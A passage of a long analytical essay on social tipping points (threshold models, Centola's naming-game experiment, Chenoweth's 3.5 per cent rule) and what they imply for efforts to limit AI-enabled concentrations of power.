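For work aimed at AI-enabled concentration, the dates are evidence against this explanation. The Future of Life Institute opened its round in 2024, partly to find out who was working on the problem, and Longview followed with a broader one in 2026. Funders and researchers have been entering the field, and there is no visible record of closed organisations or abandoned programmes. This isn't conclusive, because people who judged the problem hopeless and chose something else would leave no record. 80,000 Hours' own advice that most people stay out for now may also explain some of the shortage.

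The suspicion applies more strongly to the older tools that newcomers might use. Longview notes that most of its twelve areas already have active research communities. The Future of Life Institute points out that today's largest technology companies became powerful even though most core technology products have open-source alternatives, which anyone may use and modify. Someone who proposes open AI models as the remedy has to explain why they would work better than open-source software did.

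Of the three meanings of "neglected", the evidence supports *thinly funded*, if one counts only work on the extreme, AI-enabled case. It contradicts *low-scored*, at least for 80,000 Hours, which ranks the problem at or near the top. It is still unclear whether the problem is *underrated*, because that depends on how much good the next few million dollars would do, and there is no public measure of what the first few million achieved.

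## The case that a committed minority can tip a society

How much good the next few million dollars could do depends partly on whether reformers have to win change one piece at a time. George Monbiot, a British environmental campaigner and Guardian columnist, thinks they don't. In *Our Path* (2022), he argued that campaigners waste effort when they water down their demands to placate their fiercest opponents. He argued that they should speak to people who already agree and keep expanding that group until about 25 per cent of the population accepts the new idea. After that, he wrote, almost everyone goes along with it, and people who fought the change come to believe that they always supported it.

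Monbiot bases this on conformity. In *Domino Theory* (2021), he wrote that most people side with the status quo, whatever it is. That normally protects the existing order, but once enough people have changed their minds, the rest sense the shift and their conformity helps the reformers instead.

He took the figure of 25 per cent from experiments that the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018, in which a committed minority of roughly that size overturned a convention in small online groups. On Centola's account, small groups get their power from commitment, not from wealth or authority. Because their members won't give up their convention, everybody who deals with them has a reason to adopt it, and this continues until the group reaches critical mass.

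Monbiot is inconsistent about what the 25 per cent have to do. *Social tipping points are probably overrated* (Özden, 2024) quotes him describing people "committed to systemic change", and in *Domino Theory* Monbiot wanted to mobilise them for civil disobedience. Elsewhere he calls the same figure a threshold of "public acceptance". In Britain, 25 per cent is about 17 million people. Plenty of ideas have that much acceptance, but 17 million people willing to risk arrest would be, in Monbiot's phrase, "the greatest mass movement in history".

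Climate researchers have a related hope for what they call *positive tipping points*. Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues (2025) use the term, which is also their paper's title, for tipping points that lead towards a more sustainable state. Electric cars in Norway are a common example. A tax change made them cheaper than petrol cars, and by late 2021 they made up more than half of new sales. As sales grow, batteries get cheaper and chargers more common, which attracts more buyers.

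But that feedback works largely through prices, and a Norwegian driver can take part without being committed to anything. The Earthshot Prize (2026), which also promotes positive tipping points, says that to reach one, a new product must be affordable, accessible and attractive to the people who would adopt it. Alkemade and colleagues think that behaviour that is easy to copy and technologies that factories can mass-produce have the greatest potential to tip. A legal limit on a powerful company is neither, although one legislature can copy another's statute. Applying the idea to reducing concentrations of power therefore requires a mechanism that doesn't depend on falling prices, and there are at least four candidates.

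### Joining once enough others have joined

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the simplest mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's *threshold* is the share of a group that he must see join before he joins too. Granovetter's main example is a riot, where each new rioter makes the others less likely to be arrested. Someone with a threshold of zero will start a riot alone, while a cautious person might wait until 80 or 90 per cent of the crowd has joined.

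Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. The riot grows until all 100 have joined.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the same instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. Granovetter imagined that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the crowds differ by only one person.

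This matters for estimating the value of activism. If one more committed person joins the crowd that stalled, it starts with two rioters. Both people with threshold 2 then join, followed by those with thresholds 3 and 4, and eventually everybody. If he joins the crowd that was going to riot anyway, the riot only grows by one person. His counterfactual impact is therefore either enormous or almost nothing, depending on a gap in other people's thresholds that he can't see.

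In general, if *r* is the share of people who have joined so far, and *F*(*r*) is the share whose threshold is *r* or lower, then the share who have joined at the next step is *F*(*r*). The process stops when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. Granovetter applied this rule to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds cluster tightly around that average, very few people join. As the thresholds spread out, the number who join rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of roughly 12.2.

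The same rule gives the number of committed people that a campaign would have to place in such a crowd, in place of ordinary members, to bring nearly everyone in:

| Standard deviation of thresholds (average 25) | Committed people needed per 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (everyone's threshold is 25) | 25 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 13 | 0 |

The average person is equally cautious in every row, yet the campaign needs 25 committed people in one case and none in another. So the model supports the claim that a minority can tip a majority, but it gives no reason to expect the required percentage to be the same in every society.

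It also makes tipping hard to predict. Granovetter imagined a city whose residents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. He calculated that just over half of random crowds of 100 from that city would produce one rioter or none, purely because of who happened to turn up. Real crowds may be more predictable, because Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes cascades less sensitive to small gaps in thresholds. Someone who joins on a whim can fill a gap and prompt people with higher thresholds to join.

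Özden worries that believing in tipping points can lead campaigners to think their movement is close to one when it is getting nowhere, since in either case they could go years without visible progress.

In the threshold model, whatever its numbers, a cascade depends on people seeing how many others have joined. If a million people each quietly stop using a company's products and nobody notices, they set off no cascade.

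### Gaining from a match

Some choices benefit people only when others make the same choice. Drivers gain from keeping to the same side of the road, and colleagues gain from using the same file format. Suppose two people meet. Each gains *a* if both use a new norm, *b* if both use the old one, and nothing if they use different norms.

If a share *p* of the group uses the new norm, a person who adopts it gains *p* × *a* on average from a chance meeting, while a person who keeps the old norm gains (1 − *p*) × *b*. Switching is therefore the better choice once *p* is greater than *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*). This threshold is 50 per cent if the payoffs are equal, 25 per cent if matching on the new norm is worth three times as much as matching on the old one, and 75 per cent if matching on the old norm is worth three times as much.

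By this arithmetic, a committed minority of 25 per cent should fail whenever the two norms are equally good, but that assumes everyone knows the true share. In practice people tend to judge from their last few encounters, and a small sample often misleads them.

Suppose that each ordinary member remembers three meetings and uses whichever norm came up more often. If 25 per cent of the group is committed to the new norm, an ordinary member has about a 16 per cent chance of having met it at least twice in three meetings. Those who have met it that often switch, which raises the share using the new norm to 37 per cent. More people then meet it at least twice, and the share climbs to 48, 60, 74, 87 and 97 per cent. If only 10 per cent is committed, the share stops rising at about 17 per cent.

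The size of the minority needed depends on how much people remember. These figures assume a large group, random meetings and equal payoffs:

| Meetings each person remembers | Committed minority needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 11% |
| 5 | about 17% |
| 11 | about 24% |
| Enough to know the true share | 50% |

Short memories help a minority because people sometimes mistake it for a majority. A well-publicised opinion poll would remove that advantage, because everyone would know the minority's true share.

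The mechanism also depends on people gaining from matching each other, and it weakens quickly if the old norm benefits them more than the new one. If the old norm is worth three times as much, someone who remembers three meetings will switch only after meeting the new norm three times in a row. Committed people then have to make up more than two-thirds of the group, a large majority, to convert everybody.

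### Opinions that people hide

Sometimes most people already want the change but keep quiet about it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, in which people publicly state views they don't privately hold because of what they think others believe. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used it to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone. In September 1977, a CIA study found Iran to be an island of stability, and the Shah fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest.

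In Kuran's model, each person weighs reputation and integrity when choosing which side to support. Supporting either side brings rewards that grow with that side's apparent strength, but it is unpleasant to profess a view one doesn't hold. People leave the merits of a new government out of the decision because no single person's stance will determine who rules.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a sudden collapse. Let *S* be the share of people who seem to support the opposition. The reward is 10 × *S* for siding with the opposition and 10 × (1 − *S*) for siding with the government, and lying about which side you prefer subtracts 4. Someone who privately hates the government will speak up once *S* passes 30 per cent. Someone with no preference changes sides at 50 per cent, and a loyalist only at 70.

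Suppose that 60 per cent of the country hates the government, 15 per cent doesn't care and 25 per cent is loyal. As long as people believe that the opposition has 10 per cent support, nobody speaks out. Then an unexpectedly large demonstration persuades them that it has 35 per cent. The 60 per cent declare themselves, which brings over the indifferent and takes the total to 75. Even the loyalists then find it wiser to switch sides in public. The government has lost all its public support, although nobody's private opinion of it has changed.

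If only 25 per cent had hated the government, the same demonstration would have failed. Those people would have spoken up, but they would have stopped once everyone saw how few they were. A public signal helps reformers only if enough people already support them in private.

Smaller-scale studies by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, whose work a reader describes in a comment below Özden's essay, suggest that revealing hidden support for a cause helps that cause, whatever it is. When Bursztyn told men in Saudi Arabia how many other men approved of women working outside the home, the share who accepted help finding work for their wives rose by nine percentage points. In an American study, he and his co-authors told people that Donald Trump had won their county, and the share willing to donate publicly to an anti-immigration group rose from 20 to 33 per cent.

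Kuran's account of whole revolutions is harder to test, because outsiders can confirm hidden opposition only after people stop hiding it. Until then, a country where most people truly support the government looks the same from outside as one where they are pretending. His *Now out of Never* extends the account to Eastern Europe in 1989, again explaining an uprising that succeeded. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2020), which used computer simulations to test Kuran's model, treats revolutionary cascades as possible but rare.

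### One vote that changes the rule

Laws create more mechanical tipping points. In a legislature of 100 members, a bill with 50 votes usually fails, but one more vote makes it binding on everybody, including people who hate it. The reader who described Bursztyn's work makes this point too, and adds that people learn from a new law what their society values, which can shift opinion further.

A small change in opinion can give a bill a majority. Suppose each member of a 100-seat legislature votes as most of their district wishes. In 45 districts a solid majority wants the reform, in ten districts 49 per cent want it, and in the other 45 hardly anyone does. If support in those ten districts rises by two points, national support rises by only a fifth of a point, but the bill goes from 45 votes to 55.

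Monbiot's advice to seize every opening fits this mechanism better than his 25 per cent threshold does. His example in *Our Path* is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where citizens introduced participatory budgeting after the Workers' Party won control of the city government. Under this system, residents help decide how the city spends its money. The citizens needed a sympathetic government and a plan, but Monbiot does not say they needed the support of a quarter of the population.

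However, a law passed by a narrow margin may not last. A two-point shift back in opinion could be enough to repeal it, unless people come to depend on the law or approve of it while it is in force. Without such feedback, the vote produces a sudden change but not a social tipping point. Because the margin is narrow, opponents can also save a great deal of money by lobbying only the ten members in the middle.

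### Limiting a company or a government

The four mechanisms require different conditions, some of which are much easier to meet when the aim is to change a convention.

| Mechanism | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | People can see how many others have joined |
| Coordination | People gain by matching one another |
| Preference falsification | Many people already agree but hide it |
| Legal thresholds | Institutions count votes and enforce the result |

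People see most marches, strikes and mass resignations through the media, and IPS Journal's *Enough is enough* describes very rich owners' control of newspapers and social networks as a major obstacle to reform. Governments can also make joining more dangerous. Monbiot said in Reporterre's interview *Behind every fascist movement there is a billionaire* that recent British laws could put people in prison for ten years just for demonstrating. In Granovetter's model, a penalty like that raises everyone's threshold for joining. Monbiot thinks it can also help a movement, because people take activists more seriously when they see them suffer for their cause. Either effect could be the larger one.

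Players in a coordination game gain by matching each other, but those gains are mostly missing when people try to limit a company's power. The people who want the limit get only companionship and moral support from agreeing with each other, and the company gains nothing by agreeing with them. A company that would willingly accept a limit if its competitors did too is playing something like the coordination game, and it would join once a large enough share of them had. But if it would profit most from being the only one without the limit, no share is large enough, and someone outside the industry has to impose the limit.

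Those with the most to lose can also make the old arrangement more rewarding. Monbiot calls one version of this the pollution paradox. The more harm a business does, the more it has to spend on politics to avoid regulation. He believes that money now easily defeats democracy. This is hard to reconcile with his confidence that commitment is enough, particularly since he admits that one of his own examples of a successful tipping campaign, the rise of neoliberalism, was heavily funded.

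Support for limiting the very rich isn't especially well hidden either. Monbiot (2026), in *Money Talks*, cites a YouGov poll in which 75 per cent of Britons favoured a wealth tax on fortunes above £10 million and only 13 per cent opposed it. That is three times his tipping point, yet Britain has no such tax. People can accept an idea without being committed to it, and many of the 75 per cent may care more about other things when they vote.

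Politicians may underestimate this support. Global Tipping Points' *Civil society & political tipping* (2023) cites research in which political actors underestimated public support for a carbon tax. If politicians are making the same mistake about wealth taxes, better polling could change their positions. Monbiot's explanation is that almost the entire political class sides with the ultra-rich. If he is right, politicians know what the public wants and have decided against it, so another poll won't change their minds.

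Legal thresholds fit the case of a company best, because a law binds the company whether or not it agrees. A committed minority can influence the outcome without reaching 25 per cent if it concentrates on the few deciding votes. But this works only where losing a vote has consequences. *Our Path* opens with the complaint that politicians in many countries have learned to game their constitutions and get away with almost anything. Where a government can ignore a court or postpone an election, reformers can rely only on Kuran's mechanism, in which a ruler falls because his supporters desert him.

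Kuran's model gives some supporters more weight than others, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. Suppose that soldiers and officials hold 60 per cent of the weight and everyone else holds 40. If half the soldiers and officials join a revolt that everyone else supports, the opposition has 70 per cent and the ruler probably falls. If machines that obey only the ruler have replaced the soldiers and officials, he controls their 60 per cent, and the opposition can't exceed 40 per cent even if everyone else joins.

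## What experiments show about the size of the minority needed

Monbiot's figure of 25 per cent comes from a game that ten groups of strangers played online in 2015 (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*). The researchers recruited 194 people over the internet and assigned them at random to the groups. Each group had 20 to 30 members, including some *confederates*, who secretly worked for the researchers.

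In each round, the members met in random pairs, and both partners saw the same photograph of a face. Each typed a name for it. If the names matched, each player gained 10 cents. Otherwise each lost 10 cents, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw only what they and their partner had typed. They didn't know how many people were in the group, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. Even so, every group soon settled on a single name.

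All the confederates then began typing a different name and kept using it until the game ended. They chose names that had often won in earlier experiments, such as Mary, so that the new name would be a fair alternative to the old one. In five groups, the confederates made up about 17 to 21 per cent of the members. All five attempts failed, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players used the new name in the last round. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent of the members, and 72 to 100 per cent of the other players switched. One of these five groups had only one more confederate than the failed group it was paired with.

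### What ten groups can establish

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If five of the ten groups would have switched regardless of the number of confederates, the probability that they would be exactly the five with the larger minorities is 1 in 252.

The experiment is much less precise about where the threshold lies. No group had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent, and the groups were so small that each person made up 3 to 5 per cent of the total. Five successes are also too few to show that a minority above 25 per cent wins reliably. If its true chance of winning were only 55 per cent, it would still win all five trials about one time in 20. There could be a sharp threshold, or the chance of winning could rise steeply as the minority grows somewhere between 20 and 30 per cent of the group.

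The researchers had a model that predicted the threshold, and they chose minority sizes on either side of it. In the model, each player remembers the names that his last few partners used and types whichever came up most often. Earlier experiments on the same website suggested that players behaved as if they remembered about 12 encounters, and with that memory the model predicts a threshold of 24.2 per cent. It also predicted about 80 per cent of the players' individual choices. This makes the result more credible than it would be from ten groups alone, at least for this game.

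In the model in the supplement by Centola and colleagues, the threshold stays at 24.2 per cent for every population from 1,000 to 100,000, but it changes a great deal if people have longer memories or prefer one of the names. Its stability across population sizes therefore does not by itself justify applying it to a whole country.

| Encounters each player remembers | Reward for matching on the old name, compared with the new | Committed minority needed |
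|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equal | just over 10% |
| 12 | Equal | 24% |
| 100 | Equal | 40% |
| 12 | Half as large | under 10% |
| 12 | Twice as large | about 43% |

The supplement gives no figure for the last row and says only that a minority can still win. The 43 per cent comes from applying the model's rule to a large group. The paper says that overcoming a bias towards the old convention takes only a marginal increase, which may be true of a slight bias but isn't true of a twofold one.

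The paper also warns that 25 per cent is not a universal value. Sloane, writing for the university's press office in *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, nonetheless applied the figure to "any type of movement or initiative". She added that minorities still won when the researchers doubled and tripled the pay for keeping the old norm, but the paper and its supplement describe varying the payoffs only in computer simulations.

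### Names that nobody cares about

Özden thinks the experiment is neat but gives "extremely little evidence" that 25 per cent is a likely threshold for anything people care about. His first objection is that nobody minds whether a stranger in a photograph is called Mary or Sarah. Eating meat and owning a car are part of people's traditions and ambitions, so he expects them to be much harder to change.

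An experiment around the 2020 American election supports him. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, formed groups of 12 people, each made up of supporters of one party, and analysed 68 of the groups. Players met in random pairs and chose between two buttons. A round was worth $2 to each player if they chose the same button and 50 cents if they didn't, and the researchers paid out for five rounds picked at random.

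Once a group had settled on one button, the researchers offered about half of its members $3.50 for pressing the other one, whatever their partner did. Everyone else kept the original payoffs. If the whole group switched, nobody would lose money and about half would gain.

In some groups the buttons carried the symbols @ and #. In the rest they carried pictures of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump. The pictures had no effect on the payoffs, but they had a large effect on the players. These are the shares who chose the new button in the final round:

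| Labels on the buttons | Players offered the bonus | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| @ and # | 94% | 76% |
| Partisan pictures | 66% | 22% |

With neutral symbols, most of the players who weren't offered a bonus followed those who were. With partisan pictures, a third of the players refused the bonus, and few others followed the players who took it. The groups stayed divided and kept losing money through mismatches.

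Ehret and colleagues tested only one size of intervention, so their experiment can't locate a threshold, but it does show that even an intervention affecting half the group can fail. In terms of Centola's model, the pictures made the old choice worth more to people than its monetary payoff. The same could happen to a proposal to limit AI companies if it became one party's cause, because supporters of the other party would then have a reason to reject it whatever they thought of the companies. Ehret and colleagues suggest that reformers first try to weaken the link between the issue and people's identity, but acknowledge there is little evidence on how well this works.

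The threshold can differ greatly even between meaningless labels. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a version of the naming game with copies, or agents, of the same language model (an AI system that produces text) as players. Baronchelli had also worked on Centola's experiment. The agents chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each received a record of its last few encounters. The researchers started every agent on the same letter, then added committed agents that always gave the other one.

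The four models tested date from 2023 and 2024. For Llama 3, a committed group of 2 per cent was enough in one direction, or one agent in a population of 48. For Llama 2, the figure was as high as 67 per cent, a majority of 16 agents out of 24. Agents running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

The cause was a bias that hardly showed in an agent's first choice. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 agents with no history to pick a letter, they chose Q and M about equally often. But an agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the two letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Asymmetries like this built up as the agents interacted, until one letter was much harder to displace than the other.

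People may not behave like this, and Ashery and colleagues call for more tests on human groups. But if people behave at all similarly, asking each person separately in a survey which of two rules they prefer could miss most of what determines how many committed people a campaign needs.

### Being paid to agree

Özden's second objection is that Centola's players earned money for agreeing. People who change their behaviour for a cause often pay to do so, as buyers of electric cars and meat substitutes tend to. He adds that one can't tell from the game whether a player has changed his mind or just wants another 10 cents.

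The second point is right, but it matters only for some purposes. If women can work without harassment because their colleagues have learned to behave, the colleagues' private opinions matter less. But a campaign to pass a law by secret ballot can't rely on outward conformity.

The first point is weaker than it looks, because the payments initially favoured the old name. Suppose that a quarter of a player's partners use the new name and the rest use the old one. A player who types the new name wins 10 cents in one encounter out of four and loses 10 cents in the other three, an average loss of 5 cents, while a player who types the old name gains 5 cents on average. The confederates had to overcome this difference, and the payments favoured the new name only after many players had switched.

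Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied this penalty for moving first in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. In their laboratory groups, players' preferences gradually shifted away from the established norm, and each player had to weigh the benefit of following the new preference against the penalty for acting differently from the others. For 96 per cent of the groups, a threshold model like Granovetter's correctly predicted whether the players would abandon the norm.

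The players often stayed with a norm that had become bad for them. When Andreoni and colleagues let them set the penalty for non-conformity, they made it too high, which kept the bad norm in place. Those who started a change tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity more than the others. Interventions that helped everyone understand the benefits of changing led most groups to abandon the norm.

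Rewards for agreement therefore hold the old norm in place for longer and then speed up its collapse, whereas Özden fears that they simply make change easier. His objection is strongest where such rewards are missing, as they mostly are when people try to limit a company's power.

The 96 per cent figure also may not hold outside the laboratory. In an experiment, researchers can control what people gain from each choice, so they know most of the model's inputs. A campaigner would have to estimate the same quantities for millions of people, who may be hiding their views.

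### Meeting one person at a time

Özden takes his third objection from a blog post by Peter Licari. Centola's players met one anonymous partner at a time, but in real life people learn what is normal from groups of friends, social media and the news.

Groups can tip without such isolation. Ehret and colleagues showed their players the choices of ten group members after every round, and the groups with neutral symbols still tipped. The number of partners each player has also seems to matter little. In simulations in the supplement to Centola's paper, limiting each player to ten fixed partners lowers the threshold slightly, but it stays above 20 per cent.

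Better information helps Özden's case. A minority gains when people mistake it for the majority, and people who follow the news and see opinion polls are less likely to make that mistake than Centola's players were.

Özden also points to a study of coffee cups with a threshold of 50 to 65 per cent. *Social Tipping Interventions Can Promote the Diffusion or Decay of Sustainable Consumption* (2021) covers 162,523 purchases of hot drinks at four Swiss university cafeterias, where customers could take a paper cup or a reusable mug that they had to return. At two cafeterias, a sign on the counter asked people to use mugs and gave the share who had done so the week before. A third had a sign without the figures, and the fourth had no sign. The signs stayed up for eight weeks.

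| Sign at the cafeteria | Mug use before | Last week with the sign | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and weekly figures, high starting level | 40.9% | 73.6% | 63.8% on average |
| Request and weekly figures, low starting level | 21.3% | 7.3% | fell below 2.0% |
| Request only | 53.5% | 52.2% | 48.9% on average |

The threshold comes only from the cafeteria in the first row. Mug use there jumped from 40.9 to 64.6 per cent in the sign's third week. Before the sign went up, it had once reached 48.7 per cent without rising further, so the study places the tipping point somewhere between 50 and 65 per cent, and describes this as speculation after the fact. At the third cafeteria, mug use rose to 75.2 per cent and then fell all the way back, so a few weeks of high use don't necessarily mean that a norm has tipped.

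Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't contradict Centola's. It is a critical mass, measured as the share of all drinks that people bought in mugs, while Centola's 25 per cent is the size of a committed minority. In Centola's model, if nobody is committed and the two names are equally good, the new name has to pass 50 per cent before it spreads by itself. One would expect a slightly higher figure for mugs, because they are less convenient than paper cups.

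The second cafeteria may offer campaigners the more useful lesson, that publicising weak support could discourage the people they hope to attract. The sign there said that about a fifth of people were using mugs, which implied that four-fifths weren't, and mug use then fell by two-thirds. Use may already have been falling, though, and one cafeteria can't settle the matter. *Testing Social Norms and Financial Incentives to Increase Reusable Cups Consumption* (Meir and Hochman, 2026), a newer café test, reports null findings and concludes that cheap measures of this kind may bring only modest gains where convenience drives the choice.

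### An opponent who responds

Across these experiments and the model, attachment to the old norm, long memories and accurate information about how many people support it tend to raise the threshold, while a preference for the new norm lowers it. None of them includes an organised defender of the old norm. Centola's confederates faced people who would use any name that earned them money, and nobody could hire opposing confederates, raise the reward for keeping the old name or remove the people promoting the new one.

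Much of the research on deliberate tipping has the same gap. Eker, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping*, classified 36 articles and found that most covered only the feedback that drives a change forward. Their paper identifies polarisation and resistance from industry as forces that work against the change.

Centola's model gives a rough idea of how an opponent of change could raise the threshold. If 20 per cent of a large group will never give up the old name, and everyone else remembers 12 encounters, the minority needed to win over most of the rest rises from 24 to about 27 per cent of the whole group. Recruiting a fifth of the population would take a lot of effort for a gain of three points. Doubling the reward for keeping the old name works far better, raising the threshold to about 43 per cent. Employers do something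 similar when they promote staff who keep quiet, as do governments when they imprison demonstrators.

An opponent who loses can also try again. When both names earn equal rewards, they are interchangeable in the model, so a new convention is as vulnerable to a committed minority as the old one was. Centola's confederates kept typing the new name until the end of the game, so the experiment doesn't show how well the change would have lasted after they left and others began to push back.

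Governments can use committed minorities too. Centola and colleagues cite research on China's "50 Cent Party", whose members the government rewards for anonymously steering social media conversations away from grievances and towards national pride. If the size of a committed group matters more than its members' sincerity, anyone who can pay enough people has an advantage over a movement that has to persuade them. Language models could make this cheaper, since one operator can run many agents that never change their position. Ashery and colleagues warn that tipping points could be used for social control, but they tested only AI agents and leave mixed groups of agents and people to later research.

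## What protests, norms and laws show outside the laboratory

A government can use police, prisons and money against an uprising, so past uprisings are better evidence than the experiments of how a minority fares when its opponent responds.

The best-known finding from that history is the *3.5 per cent rule*, which the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth presented in a 2013 talk. In the campaigns Chenoweth had studied, no government had survived once protests against it drew 3.5 per cent of the population at their peak. In the United States, that would be nearly 12 million people.

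### Counting uprisings

The rule comes from a data set of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, which Chenoweth built with fellow political scientist Maria Stephan. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), a campaign had to involve at least 1,000 people and seek to overthrow a regime, end an occupation or secede. Campaigns that sought only reform were left out. A campaign succeeded only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. By these criteria, the American civil rights movement doesn't appear in the data, and India's independence movement is only a partial success because the British took too long to leave.

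The data set later grew to 628 campaigns, running up to 2019. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, gives the outcomes of the 565 that had ended:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

The researchers usually measured participation in a nonviolent campaign by estimating the size of its largest demonstration. They didn't add up everyone who took part over the whole campaign, as the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, explains. This makes the 3.5 per cent not comparable with the 25 per cent in Centola's experiment, which included everybody who was committed to the new name. Chenoweth thinks a crowd of that size usually has far more supporters at home, but nobody can say how many without opinion polls.

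Chenoweth qualified the rule in an April 2020 paper, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, which calls the figure a description of past movements and not necessarily a target for future ones. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population joined it at its peak. Brunei is a second exception. Both countries were small monarchies with powerful foreign protectors, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain. The paper also notes that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent, so reaching it isn't necessary for success either.

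So few movements reach 3.5 per cent participation that even a perfect record would not have ruled out failures. If 20 campaigns had passed the threshold and the true chance of winning were only 86 per cent, all 20 would still win about one time in 20. There is also no sign that the chance of success jumps at 3.5 per cent. Convergence's *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy* notes that the data set puts the Palestinian uprising of 1990 at 3.45 per cent and counts it as a failure. Taken literally, the rule implies that another 2,000 people would have ended the Israeli occupation. The magazine adds that many of the participation figures are rough estimates, especially for older campaigns.

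Large crowds may also be partly a result of success. In Kuran's model, people who have hidden their opposition start to protest once the government looks weak. If officials are already deserting a ruler, the crowd could pass 3.5 per cent because he is about to fall. A crowd of the same size in a stable country might achieve much less.

Chenoweth warns that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people aim for its threshold. Nearly all the campaigns in the data came before the rule was famous, and most came before organisers could summon a crowd online. A march of that size was evidence of a strong movement when it took months to organise, but it is weaker evidence if a few popular accounts can produce one in a week.

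The "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump come closest to a test of this. The Connector's *Why the 3.5% Rule is the Wrong Metric for The Defiance* puts attendance at about 5 million in June 2025, perhaps 7 million that October and a claimed 8 million in March 2026. The last figure is about 2.3 per cent of the population, so the rule does not yet apply. Some organisers had told supporters that change was inevitable once 3.5 per cent of the population took part.

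### Why uprisings now fail more often

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent from 2010 to 2019. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth attributes the decline mainly to changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010, and movements came to rely on marches while neglecting strikes and other forms of disruption.

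By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on what governments had learned. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on demonstrators, some because they thought they saw a friend or a cousin in the crowd. Rulers have since trained their forces to resist sympathy for protesters, purged officers of doubtful loyalty and brought in foreigners to do the shooting. They also share intelligence and advice.

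It is hard to tell which explanation matters more. Armed revolts have also become less successful, with only 8 per cent succeeding since 2010, and an overreliance on marches can't explain that. But armed groups lost much of their foreign funding when the Cold War ended, so their decline doesn't prove that governments have become better at resisting all kinds of opposition.

A recent study by Ida Rudolfsen, Marianne Dahl and two colleagues suggests that the high success rates may be limited to one period of history. They examined whether mass protest made autocracies more likely to become democracies between 1900 and 2019. According to Digi24's *De ce protestele masive nu mai aduc democrația*, a Romanian news report, they found a strong link only from the early 1980s until about the Arab Spring of 2011. Before then, protests made rulers more likely to fall, but democracies didn't systematically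 replace them. In Ethiopia, for instance, a military dictatorship replaced the emperor in 1974. For the years after 2011, the researchers found no systematic link even between protest and the fall of regimes, and they don't know why.

This is a bigger problem for the rule than Bahrain and Brunei are. If the relationship between protest and success changes between periods, campaigners can't apply an average from the past century to the next decade unless they have reason to think conditions will resemble those of the 1980s and 1990s.

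### The uprisings that nobody recorded

Historians can miss a peaceful movement that collapses after a few weeks much more easily than a successful revolution or a war that kills thousands. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much such omissions could matter to the claim that nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones.

Dworschak first reran the eight statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's book and got the same estimates. But in three of them, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant by itself. The book had marked it as significant because nonviolence and the number of participants were significant together. He then simulated adding failed nonviolent campaigns to the data. On average, adding just one was enough to overturn the main finding.

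The data set is probably missing more campaigns than that. Another political scientist, Lehoucq, listed 13 that he thought it had overlooked in South America alone. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that some cases were missing but replied that Lehoucq may have used different rules for including them. Dworschak concludes that this comparison can't settle whether civil resistance works better than violence, not that civil resistance fails.

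These gaps probably matter less for the 3.5 per cent rule, because historians are unlikely to overlook a march by one person in 29. They matter more to a funder who would have to choose between groups before anyone knew which would grow, as with Extinction Rebellion. Suppose the record includes 50 campaigns, 25 of which won, but omits another 150 that died out before reaching 1,000 people. The success rate among all attempts is then 12.5 per cent, not 50.

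### Telling Saudi men what other men think

Researchers can run experiments on changes smaller than a revolution. In Bursztyn's Saudi study, he and two other economists, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, privately asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then asked each man to guess how many of the other men in his session had said yes. About 87 per cent of the men had said yes, but most guessed too low.

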